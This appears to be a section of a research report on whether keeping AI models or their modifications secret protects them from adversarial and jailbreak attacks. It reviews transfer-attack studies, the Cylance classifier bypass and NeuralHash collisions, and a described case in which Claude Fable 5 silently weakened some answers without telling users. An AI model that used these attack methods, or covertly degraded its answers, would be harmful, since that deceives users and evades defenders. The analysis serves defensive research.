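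Neo therefore depends on two secrets, the hidden images and the training data. The developer can replace the hidden images with another training run, but it can't replace the training data. The hospital needed Neo because it couldn't collect new images. The experiments leave open how much the secrecy of the training data matters. If it matters a lot, Neo fails the condition that a secret be easy to replace. Shan and colleagues also think someone could probably design stronger adaptive attacks.

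### Choosing the hidden data

Neo picks its hidden images at random. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (2024), Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, from the same research group, tried to choose these images so that attacks would not transfer in the first place.

Their theory concerns a classifier that separates two classes of points on a plane with a straight line. Adding one well-placed point to the training data tilts the line. The *attackable region* contains the points of one class that fall on the wrong side of the line, so the classifier mistakes them for the other class. If the lines of two versions tilt in opposite directions and cross in the right place, their attackable regions don't overlap, and no attack on the first version works on the second. A randomly placed point tilts the second line in the same direction as the first half the time, so random placement often fails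 to separate the regions.

Ding and colleagues extend this to longer sequences by alternating between the two tilts and shifting the line slightly each time. They then bound the share of all earlier versions' attackable regions that is also attackable in the next version. In their proof's worked example, the bound is 17% for four versions, 32% for six and 37% for eight.

That share equals the attacker's success rate only if the attacker picks points at random. In this construction, the attackable regions of versions with the same tilt lie one inside another and share a corner. An attacker who has seen one version of each tilt can choose a point in each corner, and for any later version, one of those two points will work. The spammer who adds a few extra harmless words to leave a margin does the same thing. The theory gives a good reason to choose the second version carefully, but much less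 confidence that an eighth version will resist attack.

For neural networks, the developer chooses a replacement by testing candidates. It first trains an ordinary model and looks at its *features*, the numbers the model uses internally to represent each image. The developer takes the features of images at the edge of a class and multiplies them by 1.1 to 1.5, which moves them into an area with no real images. It then alters generated images until they have those features, and adds them to the training data labeled as the class it wants to protect. Repeating this with different features produces 50 candidate models. After a leak, the developer builds attacks on all the leaked versions together, tries them on every candidate and deploys the one that resists best.

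The table shows how often PGD attacks built on all earlier versions fooled each new version on CIFAR-10.

| Version attacked | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 7% | 26% | 35% | 51% | 61% | 71% | 75% |
| With Neo's filter | 1% | 7% | 10% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 22% |

Differences between versions can evidently stop more attacks than they did in Neo, at least at first. After one leak, the chosen version stopped 93% of attacks without any filter. But by the eighth version, three in four attacks would have succeeded without the filter.

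Ding and colleagues also retested Neo's random choice of hidden images. Attacks on its eighth version succeeded 99.9% of the time without the filter and 56% with it, whereas in the original tests Neo kept the success rate to about 20% after seven leaks. Among other differences, the retest counted only attack images that had already fooled an earlier version, and it protected one class instead of all ten. Even so, the filter caught only about 44% of attacks, compared with 81% in the original, which suggests that the figure of seven leaks depends heavily on how it is measured. Even the improved system with the filter kept the success rate to 20% for only about four leaks on CIFAR-10.

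Ordinary accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 and faces, and on skin cancer it rose from 88.7% to 90.5%, perhaps because the hidden images acted as extra training data. The main drawback is the computation needed to train the pool. At the reported speeds, training 50 CIFAR-10 models takes nearly ten hours on one graphics processor. The developer can train them in advance to replace a leaked version immediately, but Ding and colleagues found that the method required too much computation to test on ImageNet. Most of their results also cover only one protected class, so an attacker could target another. With three protected classes and the filter, attacks on the eighth version succeeded 27% of the time.

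No other research group appears to have published a test or a break of either system.

### Replacing models on a schedule

A developer that can't be sure of noticing a leak might rotate its models whether or not it has detected one. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) tested four systems that keep changing the model. DeepMTD makes new models by randomly perturbing a base model's weights whenever the system is idle. Morphence makes new models after a set number of queries. MTDeep and StratDef choose from a fixed collection of models.

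The attackers were weaker than Neo's because they had no weights and didn't know the models were changing. They sent the system up to about 1,500 programs, trained four substitute models of different kinds on its answers, and kept attack programs that fooled at least three of the four. Up to 96% of these attacks evaded detection on two sets of Android programs, and up to 42% on a set of Windows programs, which the attackers could alter in fewer ways. StratDef, which deliberately combines different kinds of model, resisted the attacks best overall.

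A program that had fooled DeepMTD, Morphence or MTDeep once fooled it again in all 100 repeated attempts. The models kept changing but shared the same weaknesses, so the attacker rarely had to start again. Attackers did even better when they kept modifying a program until the real system accepted it, instead of using substitute models. Their average success rates ranged from 69% to 90% across the defences tested.

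The type of change seems to matter more than its frequency. Nasr and colleagues tried hiding which bytes of a file their classifier reads. Attackers who trained up to 4,096 substitute models with other choices of bytes succeeded more than 90% of the time. Scrambling the bytes with one round of AES under a secret key worked much better. Attackers who trained 512 substitutes under other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Neo has not yet been tested this way.

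### What language models would need

Shan and colleagues tested Neo only on images and left other uses to future work. A language-model developer could treat a stolen or published base model as the first leaked version and compare the deployed model with it. Neo trains each new version from scratch, but the developer couldn't afford to do that, so it would have to fine-tune in a way that changes which attacks succeed without changing ordinary answers.

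The filter would also need a new formula. An image classifier returns its most probable class, but a language model usually draws its answer at random, one token at a time. Suppose that the new version writes an answer r to a prompt x and that the filter compares the two versions' losses on it. The difference is

ln p_leaked(r | x) − ln p_new(r | x).

For any prompt, this gap can't be above zero when averaged over answers sampled from the new version, because no other model can give those answers a higher log-probability on average than the new version does. An attack therefore wouldn't reliably produce the positive gap that Neo's filter checks for.

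The developer could instead compare the probabilities that the two versions give to fixed phrases. Gradient attacks on language models often search for a prompt that makes the model begin by agreeing to help. If the leaked version gives such an opening a probability of 0.9 and the new version gives it 0.3, the log probabilities differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. But an attacker who knew of the check could aim for an opening that isn't on the developer's list.

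A harder problem is that an attack on a language model may work without being closely tuned to any version. Loosely tuned attacks on images seldom transfer, which protected Neo. Two weak attacks transferred less than 12% of the time on three of the four tasks. Attackers have more options with language. For example, rephrased requests still often worked on Llama 3 after Wertheizer and colleagues had modified it. A person can write such a request without using any weights, and the filter would probably find no difference to detect.

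Other filters look for suspicious prompts without using leaked versions. Some measure *perplexity*, which is how unlikely a piece of text is according to a model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* (2024) describes a perplexity filter that caught every attack made of gibberish tokens but missed other kinds. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) tracks how the model's uncertainty changes from token to token, and gives examples of fluent attack prompts that this method flagged and a perplexity filter missed. A version of Neo for language models would be worth the extra resources only if it caught attacks that these filters miss.

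The extra computation could be substantial. *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis* warns that running even one extra language model as a check can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and after seven leaks Neo would run seven. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likewise lists computation as a drawback of defences that switch between several language models. Scoring a fixed phrase would reduce the burden, because it takes much less computation than writing an answer.

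False positives would also be harder to tolerate. At Neo's usual rate of 5%, a service that receives a million ordinary requests a day would wrongly reject 50,000 of them. The developer could send flagged requests to a slower second check instead of rejecting them, but that check would have to work.

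## Experiments with fine-tuned language models

When a developer fine-tunes a language model to make a secret variant, an attacker may also have the original weights. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how many jailbreaks that work on the original model still work on the fine-tuned one.

The experiments used eight open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five public datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics problems. The attacker has the base model's weights and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it, but has no access to the target, even to send it a message. The fine-tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests that were stated plainly, so the successes below come from the attacks and not from fine-tuning having weakened the models' safety training.

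The table gives the success rate for 100 harmful requests, averaged over each base model's five variants. The last column is for a method that Tan and colleagues designed to produce prompts that transfer.

| Base model | Standard attack, with the variant's weights | Standard attack, carried over from the base model | Transfer method, carried over from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
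| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

### Why fine-tuning looks protective at first

Secret fine-tuning seems to protect a model considerably against the standard attack. Without the fine-tuned variant's weights, the attacker's success falls by half on Llama 2 7B and by almost two thirds on Llama 3 8B. However, the transfer method, which doesn't use those weights, was more successful on all eight models than the standard attack was with access to them.

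The standard attack does not account for changes in a model's weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that such attacks overfit by relying on details of one model's parameters that another model doesn't share. In an example built on Llama 2 7B, the added attack text accounted for 63% of the influence on how that model interpreted the request, but only 35% on Llama 2 13B, which again responded to the harmful words and refused. If a developer tests its secret variant with this kind of attack, the result mostly reflects how fragile the attack is.

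Comparing each attack's success rate on the fine-tuned variants with its rate on the base model shows the effect of fine-tuning itself. On Llama 2 7B, the standard attack succeeded 45% of the time against the base model and 24.4% against the variants, so about 54% of its successes carried over. The transfer method went from 87% to 69.6%, so 80% carried over. Across the eight models, the share that carried over was roughly 36–56% for the standard attack and 67–89% for the transfer method. These shares are estimates of p, the share of variants on which an attack works, and the higher range is the relevant one for an adaptive attacker. By that measure, undisclosed fine-tuning stopped between a tenth and a third of the attacks that worked on the base model.

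The high figures all come from one method. No other method designed for transfer exceeded 42.4%, though two attacks not designed for it reached 76% and 79% on DeepSeek 7B. The successful method also had access to four other fine-tuned variants of the same base model. An attacker can download such variants if the base is a popular open model, but would have to make them for a stolen one. Making each 7-billion-parameter variant took Tan and colleagues about 45 minutes on eight H100 processors.

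The attacker doesn't need many stand-ins, and they don't have to resemble the target model. Against one Llama 2 7B variant, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with a single stand-in and 67% with three. Against a variant trained on programming, it succeeded 72% of the time with three stand-ins that included another programming variant, and 76% with three that didn't. An attacker can therefore succeed against a model that its developer has secretly retrained on extra data, without guessing what the data were.

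Two people read 50 of the answers counted as successes and judged that 37 contained specific, usable harmful content. The other 13 complied with the request but were too vague or incomplete to be useful.

### Low-rank training, preference training and rounding

Tan and colleagues also tried the transfer method on models changed in other ways, all starting from the same general instruction dataset. These changes included low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA); preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people tend to prefer; quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory; and watermarking, which biases the choice of words so that software can later recognise the text.

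| Change | Lowest of eight models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 62% | 83% | 75% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 66% | 85% | 77% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 54% | 76% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning, then 8-bit quantisation | 62% | 86% | 76% |
| Fine-tuning, then 4-bit quantisation | 57% | 82% | 74% |
| Fine-tuning, then watermarking | 64% | 85% | 76% |

Only preference training made much difference, and it still left two attacks in three working.

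The quantisation results help in judging direct perturbation with random noise. Four-bit quantisation rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, which changes nearly every weight slightly. Rounding is predictable, unlike random noise, but the attacker here didn't exploit this, so the test shows how little a change of this size disturbs an attack. Random noise of similar size would presumably disturb it about as little. A developer could add more noise, but would then have to check how much this degraded the model.

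The method worked somewhat less well on larger models, succeeding 56–64% of the time on variants of Llama 2 70B and 52–58% on variants of Llama 3 70B. Tan and colleagues made these variants with low-rank training only, and concede that full fine-tuning at this scale might give a different result. All the base models date from 2023 and 2024, and even the largest are much smaller than the models that leading companies now deploy.

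The experiments included few of the outer defences a commercial service might have. A perplexity filter stopped none of the attacks because the prompts read like ordinary language. Standing instructions to behave safely lowered the success rate by only a few points on most models. Tan and colleagues did not test account monitoring or a separate model that screens prompts and answers.

### What queries and related models give away

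An attacker who can query the variant does better still. On the five Llama 2 7B variants, query access raised the transfer method's average success from 69.6% to 79.4%. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) trained a source model on a target's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks built on the trained model transferred to the target more often. A developer can't practically prevent this by refusing such prompts, because ordinary users send harmless prompts too.

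Hiding which base model the variant came from offers limited protection. Attacks usually worked best when built on the right base model, but those built on a different one often still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Tan and colleagues also cite research that identified the base model from a service's answers with over 90% accuracy.

They also used each Llama 2 7B variant to attack the other four, and report moderate but consistent success. The variants differed by task, not by customer, but the experiment is close to a test of whether one customer's copy helps an attacker attack another customer's copy.

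Wertheizer and colleagues measured how well attacks transferred between 19 models, several of them fine-tuned from Mistral 7B by different groups. Attacks built on one of these, OpenChat, worked 77% of the time on OpenChat itself and 78% on Starling, whose internal responses to harmful requests were almost identical to OpenChat's. Within families of related models, this similarity predicted transfer closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

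Fine-tuning can still greatly affect which attacks succeed. Attacks built on Mistral 7B worked 72% of the time on one descendant, NeuralChat, and 12% of the time on another, Hermes-2. But attacks built on Hermes-2's own weights worked on it only 9% of the time. Its advantage seems to come from ordinary robustness, which remains even if the weights leak, rather than from its differences from Mistral.

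Evidence on successive versions of a commercial model is thinner. *REPRO* (2026), a study of automated testing for jailbreaks, reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with minimal adaptation, but gives no success rates. If this holds up, it is discouraging for secret modifications, since they normally change a model far less than a new version does.

According to *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks that alter the numbers inside a model instead of its input text reliably fail to transfer. This does little to protect a developer, because an attacker without the deployed weights can only send inputs anyway.

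### Fine-tuning meant to block transfer

The variants in *One Leak Away* were fine-tuned for ordinary tasks, so they show what happens when a developer relies on fine-tuning it might have done anyway. Other methods deliberately change how a model responds to harmful requests. Wertheizer and colleagues compared their method, AnchorRep, with four earlier ones. The table shows the results for 100 standard attacks built using the original Mistral 7B, 77 of which worked on that model before any change. The last two columns cover harmless requests, many of which sound harmful.

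| Method | Attacks that still worked | Answers that became gibberish | Change in refusals, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 73 | 0.4% | +0.2 |
| CRL | 5 | 33.6% | +17.6 |
| RepBend | 3 | 10.0% | +9.9 |
| Circuit Breakers | 2 | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| AnchorRep | 2 | 0% | +4.1 |

RMU, which trains a model to unlearn hazardous knowledge, changed Mistral's weights, but almost every attack still worked. The other four methods stopped nearly all the attacks, so the purpose of the training matters more than whether the weights changed. Of those four, only AnchorRep left the model able to give usable answers. The other three damaged it so badly that a developer probably couldn't deploy it.

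AnchorRep lowered the success of attacks built on the original model by 75 points, compared with 36 points when the same type of attack could use the modified weights. Although the two tests used slightly different settings, roughly half of the protection seems to have depended on the attacker not having the modified weights, and the other half would remain if they leaked.

The low transfer figures may not hold against a better attack. Circuit Breakers let through only 2 of the 100 standard attacks on Mistral, but when Tan and colleagues added it to variants of Llama 3 8B, their transfer method succeeded 61.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% without it. Nobody appears to have tried that method on AnchorRep, so it is in much the same position as ordinary fine-tuning was when it had been tested only against the standard attack.

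*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit secret to the fine-tuning. The developer picks 100 rare pieces of text as traps and trains a small low-rank addition to the model so that automated searches for jailbreaks either stall or end in prompts containing a trap, which the developer can recognise. The researchers tested three models against five attacks, all of which could use feedback from the protected model.

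The reported average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%, but this counts an attack as successful only if it also escapes recognition. The models gave harmful answers in 124 of the 1,500 attempts, or 8%, and the traps identified 109 of these. Even 8% is a large improvement, but recognising an attack stops it only if the developer acts in time.

An attacker who knew all 100 traps and avoided them failed on all 25 requests tested against Qwen2.5 7B, a model on which 28% of such attacks had worked before the defence. Knowing the list let the attacker avoid being recognised, but didn't make the model comply. Most of the protection therefore survived the loss of the secret, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle, although the test covered only 25 requests and one type of attack.

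WildGuard, a separate model that screens each prompt and relies on no secret, did as well as the low-rank addition in the same experiments, bringing the average success rate down to 0.4%. It added about 2.3 seconds per request and needed 29 gigabytes of memory, whereas the low-rank addition needed 16 megabytes and added no noticeable delay. The choice between them depends mainly on speed and memory use, and a developer could use both.

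### Scrambling the weights before fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues propose a defence, PGP-Guard, that is closer to a cryptographic key. Before fine-tuning, the developer uses a secret key to rearrange the base model's weights without changing what the model does. One step reorders the neurons inside a layer together with their connections. The other multiplies some numbers in the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, by secret factors, and divides others by the same factors so that the effects cancel. In symbols, if η is the keyed rearrangement and f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x, then

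f(x; η(θ)) = f(x; θ) for every x.

Rearranging the model therefore gives no protection by itself, because every attack on the base model works equally well on the rearranged one, as in the earlier example of swapping two neurons. Any protection has to come from the fine-tuning, which starts from different numbers and so may produce a model with different weaknesses.

The defense cut the transfer method's success rate from 69.6% to 18.2% on Llama 2 7B and from 89.0% to 31.2% on DeepSeek 7B. Across all eight base models, the rate fell to between 16% and 34%, compared with 48–67% under Circuit Breakers.

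Tan and colleagues attribute the drop to the changed internal representations, but the reordering step probably contributes nothing to it. Standard training methods update a neuron's weights in the same way wherever the neuron sits in its layer, so fine-tuning a reordered network should produce the same model as fine-tuning the original, but with its neurons in a different order. If so, the huge number of possible orders adds no security, just as the largest keys added none in the block-scrambling experiments on images. The secret factors could matter, because they change how strongly each training step affects the model's behaviour. Testing the reordering and the secret factors separately would show how much each contributes to the drop.

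The researchers tested an attacker who guesses the key. For three base models, the attacker picked a random key, repeated the developer's procedure and used the result as a surrogate, doing this ten times. The best of the ten attempts succeeded 29.9% of the time on average, about five percentage points more than attacks that ignored the defence. Each attempt took about 12 processor-hours. PGP-Guard did fairly well in this test, but the attacker used the ten surrogates one at a time. Combining them, as Rusu and colleagues did with image classifiers, might make the attack more effective.

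The effect on usefulness was small in tests on Llama 2 7B. Accuracy on mathematics problems was 29.3%, compared with 28.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. The share of programming answers with valid syntax fell from 83.1% to 80.0% on one dataset and from 100% to 96.1% on another. Tan and colleagues call these differences minimal, but the drop in valid syntax might matter to a developer selling a programming assistant.

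PGP-Guard's secret is reasonably easy to replace, which is one of the two conditions for an acceptable secret. If a variant leaks, the developer can draw a new key and fine-tune again, which takes about six processor-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters. PGP-Guard less clearly meets the other condition, that nobody can extract the secret. Tan and colleagues concede that an attacker with the protected weights could work out an approximate key, and their tests gave the attacker no queries. Queries added ten points to the success rate against ordinary variants, so the 16–34% measured against PGP-Guard is best read as the rate for an attacker who has never used the service.

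## Secrecy in deployed AI systems

In the experiments on keys and fine-tuning, researchers decided in advance what the attacker would know, but people who attack deployed products find out whatever they can. In two well-documented cases, they found the model on their own computers.

### Cylance's malware classifier

Cylance's antivirus software used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. The network ran on customers' machines, so every customer had a copy, but Cylance encrypted the model file and obfuscated the code that read it. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which describes a way to get most malware past the software.

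The researchers first switched on the product's detailed logs, which showed a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. They then found the encrypted model file inside the product. The software had to decrypt the file to use it, so the key was also in the code, but the researchers didn't need it at first. They wrote a small program that passed the encrypted file to Cylance's own scoring function, and could then score as many files as they liked on their own computer.

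The model measured 7,000 features of each file, many of which depended on whether the file contained certain pieces of text. The model file listed these texts only as hashes, short codes that are hard to turn back into the original, but anyone who guesses a text can compute its hash and look for it in the list. A separate list of exceptions, which overrode the model for a few dozen families of programs, included a popular online game. The researchers suspected that Cylance had also trained the model to favour this game, so they bought the game and appended all the text in its main program to Mimikatz, whose score rose to 999.

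Only about 60 kilobytes of that text matched the model's list. When the researchers appended those 60 kilobytes several times to each of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as harmless. One of the two, Adi Ashkenazy, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took about a week. In Cylance's internal tests, the bypass succeeded 50% of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

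Cylance learned of the bypass on 18 July, the day Skylight Cyber published it, and by 21 July had a patch that it sent to customers automatically. The patch checked for tampering, made the model detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center judged that attackers could almost certainly still exploit the remaining features. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the enterprise edition, but they had no way to check.

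The encryption had the same weakness as that on the DVDs Pavlovic discusses, which carried their own key. Replacing the model wouldn't have restored secrecy for long, because every customer receives each new model, including any attacker who has bought the product. If analysing a model takes a week, the developer would have to replace it about once a week. SearchSecurity quotes Ashkenazy as expecting a real repair to involve choosing new features, retraining the model and validating it rigorously, which is much slower than releasing a new virus signature.

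Giving each customer a slightly different model probably wouldn't have helped much either. The added text moved Mimikatz's score from near one end of the scale to the other, which suggests that the attack would still have worked after small changes to the weights. This inference rests on a single file's score, and the researchers had only one version of the model to test.

### Apple's NeuralHash

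In August 2021, Apple announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photos users upload to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would run on each device and turn every photo into a 96-bit code. Unlike an ordinary hash, this code should stay the same when somebody resizes or crops the photo. The device would compare the code with an encrypted list of codes for known illegal images. Apple's servers could read the matches only once an account passed a threshold, initially 30 images.

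Apple (2021) said that the NeuralHash algorithm would be part of the operating system, where security researchers could inspect it, so the company did not plan to rely on keeping it secret. The less open parts were the list of codes and a second, independent hash that would run on Apple's servers and recheck any matches. Apple described this second hash only by its purpose, which was to reject harmless images altered to fool NeuralHash.

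An early version of NeuralHash was already on people's phones. On 18 August, a developer using the name AsuharietYgvar announced that they had found it hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Within hours, someone else produced a collision, two different images with the same code. Apple replied that the final system would use a different version.

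*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) measured how easily NeuralHash collisions could be made. The researchers extracted the network from a Mac and tried to alter 10,000 ordinary images so that they had the codes of other pictures. NeuralHash computes 96 numbers from an image, and the sign of each number determines one bit of the code. The attack uses the gradient to change the image until all 96 signs match the target, while a second term in the calculation keeps the image looking like the original. It succeeded for 90.81% of images, after an average of 1,190 steps.

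At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 33 images to get the 30 that Apple's threshold required. Apple had estimated that the chance of its system wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion, but this estimate covers only accidental matches. Apple found three false matches in tests on 100 million ordinary photos and, to be safe, assumed a rate of one in a million. An account with 100,000 photos would then average 0.1 accidental matches, so 30 would be practically impossible without an attack.

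An attacker who wanted to frame someone would still need hash codes from actual illegal images. Struppek and colleagues had no access to the real list, so they made a substitute from 20,580 dog photos and altered each image they tested to match the closest code on it. A real attacker would also have to get the altered pictures into the victim's account, then fool the second hash and a human reviewer. The second hash is the part of the design most like a secret modification. An attacker could use NeuralHash as a surrogate for it, but couldn't check whether the attack transferred.

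Someone could also alter an illegal image to change its code, so that NeuralHash never matches it. The second hash would not catch this, because it examines only images that NeuralHash has already matched.

Apple could not have replaced NeuralHash quickly. It had designed the algorithm to change only with the operating system, and child-safety organisations would presumably have had to compute a new list of codes, since Apple does not hold the illegal images. Apple also could not have given each customer a different variant without breaking its promise that every user would have the same software, which was meant to prevent anyone from secretly targeting particular accounts.

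Observers disagreed about how much the extraction mattered. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* argued that the collision was unsurprising and didn't really change the situation. Struppek and colleagues concluded that this kind of hashing was generally not ready for scanning on users' devices. Both views are reasonable, because Apple had already allowed for altered images that fool NeuralHash, so the extraction did not defeat its defence against framing users, but the attacks were so easy that this defence depended heavily on the later checks.

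### Why the public record is lopsided

The public knows about both cases because the people who extracted the models wanted to publish. Someone who uses a bypass to spread malware has good reason to keep it secret. The public record therefore leaves out secrets that attackers broke without telling anyone, as well as secrets that nobody broke.

Published attacks don't show how often secrecy fails. If 100 companies hide their models and researchers publish attacks on two of them, the other 98 secrets may be intact, or criminals may have broken half of them. Published attacks are better evidence of how secrets get out and how long a repair takes.

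Researchers also choose convenient targets. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that Cylance's product was easy to download, while CrowdStrike's rival product was harder to get, though Skylight had tried. Restricting access may have protected CrowdStrike from the same attack, or only from the publicity.

Similar software would probably take less time today than the week Skylight needed in 2019. Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, argues that language models are already useful for systematically reverse engineering the products organisations use to defend themselves. This makes secrecy a weaker defence for a model on customers' machines, but it does much less to expose one that stays on the developer's servers.

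### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers of a hosted language model send it requests but never receive its weights, so the developer can change the model without announcing it, though people sometimes notice. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) recalls users' complaints early in 2026 that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, and made it worse.

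Complaints that a model has changed are weak evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time even if nobody has changed it. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample test. The tester collects many answers from the interface and many from a reference copy of the model the provider claims to serve, then tests whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same distribution.

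The number of answers a tester needs to detect a modification depends on the size of the change. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and the deployed model does so 20% of the time. If the tester accepts a false alarm in one test out of twenty, about 20 answers from each model give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the deployed model instead says "yes" 50% of the time, the tester needs almost 400 answers from each model for the same chance of detection. Testers can combine evidence from many questions, so they can detect a small change that affects most answers with fewer answers per question.

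A change to a model can be detectable without protecting it from attack. The public dataset released with *Model Equality Testing* contains a million answers from five models, including quantised and watermarked versions. Most of Tan and colleagues' jailbreaks still worked after changes of those kinds.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to shadow APIs, which are unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The researchers tested eight model configurations from three providers, using mathematics and science questions and two sets of harmful requests. On the mathematics and science questions, answers from one provider's supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed statistically from those of the official models. LLMmap, a separate method that identifies models by characteristic patterns in their answers, also indicated a mismatch. The researchers warn that passing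 the test doesn't prove that a service provides the model it claims to, because the test covers only the questions sampled.

Tests like these are more useful to someone who has stolen a model than to an ordinary customer. If the developer keeps its weights private, a customer has no reference copy and can at best compare today's answers with ones saved earlier. Someone with the stolen base model can generate unlimited reference answers from it and needs to query only the deployed model. A developer should therefore assume that an attacker with the base model can find out that a secret modification exists.

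### Claude Fable 5 and silently weakened answers

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that changed some of its answers without notifying the user. The model, Claude Fable 5, had visible safeguards for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities by training another model on its answers. Its safeguards for requests about building frontier language models were hidden. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model and its safety tests. According to the system card, Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively, because of safeguards that "will not be visible to the user".

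As examples, the card said that Anthropic could modify the user's prompt, add a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning such as LoRA. This last method amounts to an undisclosed δ that takes effect only for certain requests. The card did not specify which methods were in use. The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), confirms that the first safeguards modified the model's capabilities at runtime and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

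Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Outside testers would have had trouble detecting such a rare change. A random sample of 1,000 requests would have triggered it 0.3 times on average, and a tester using general mathematics and science questions would probably never have triggered it. A tester who had read the card could have targeted the right subjects, because the card listed pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of AI chips.

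Anthropic had different reasons for the restriction and for hiding it. In the system card, it says the restriction was meant to reduce the risk of helping other developers build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though it says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break those terms.

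Anthropic hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company as saying that visible safeguards therefore have to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said invisible safeguards could target requests more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

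This argument has some merit. When a safeguard openly blocks a request, the user learns that the attempt failed and can keep rewording it until one version works. Square Attack uses a similar search to find images that fool a classifier. If the safeguard secretly weakens the answer instead, the user has to check the answer's quality, which might require an expensive training experiment. But an honest researcher whose request triggers the safeguard by mistake faces the same problem, and can't report a false positive without knowing that it happened.

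Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research, so progress would continue while the imbalance of power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried that the safeguard would make the model less helpful with the AI side of research on cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

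Some of these objections are to the restriction itself and would apply equally to an open refusal, while others are only to its concealment. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the restriction legitimate but the hidden safeguard a serious mistake. Willison welcomed the end of the concealment but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction as well.

Anthropic changed the policy almost immediately, apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", and revised the system card on 11 June. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request now goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user receives a notice. Software that uses the model directly receives a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has chosen to switch to the older model automatically. Openness had a drawback here too. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

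The dispute only partly shows how people would react to a secret modification meant to stop transferred attacks. Fable's safeguard was meant to make some answers worse, whereas such a modification would be meant to leave ordinary answers unchanged. But a user who noticed a poor answer could not tell which kind of change had caused it.

### What Anthropic discloses about its safeguards

Anthropic was much more open about how Fable's cybersecurity safeguard works. According to Anthropic, a probe examines the model's internal activations on all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the two verdicts together determine whether it is blocked. Anthropic also says it built the training data by starting with examples of harmful exchanges and repeatedly adding attacks generated by automated testers. The description leaves out the probe's threshold and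 the weights of either component.

This is close to what Kerckhoffs's principle recommends. Anthropic also had outsiders attack the safeguard, including the UK AI Security Institute and bug bounty participants. The company concluded that breaking the safeguard was extremely difficult but not impossible. In one test of the ability to exploit software flaws, the safeguard flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

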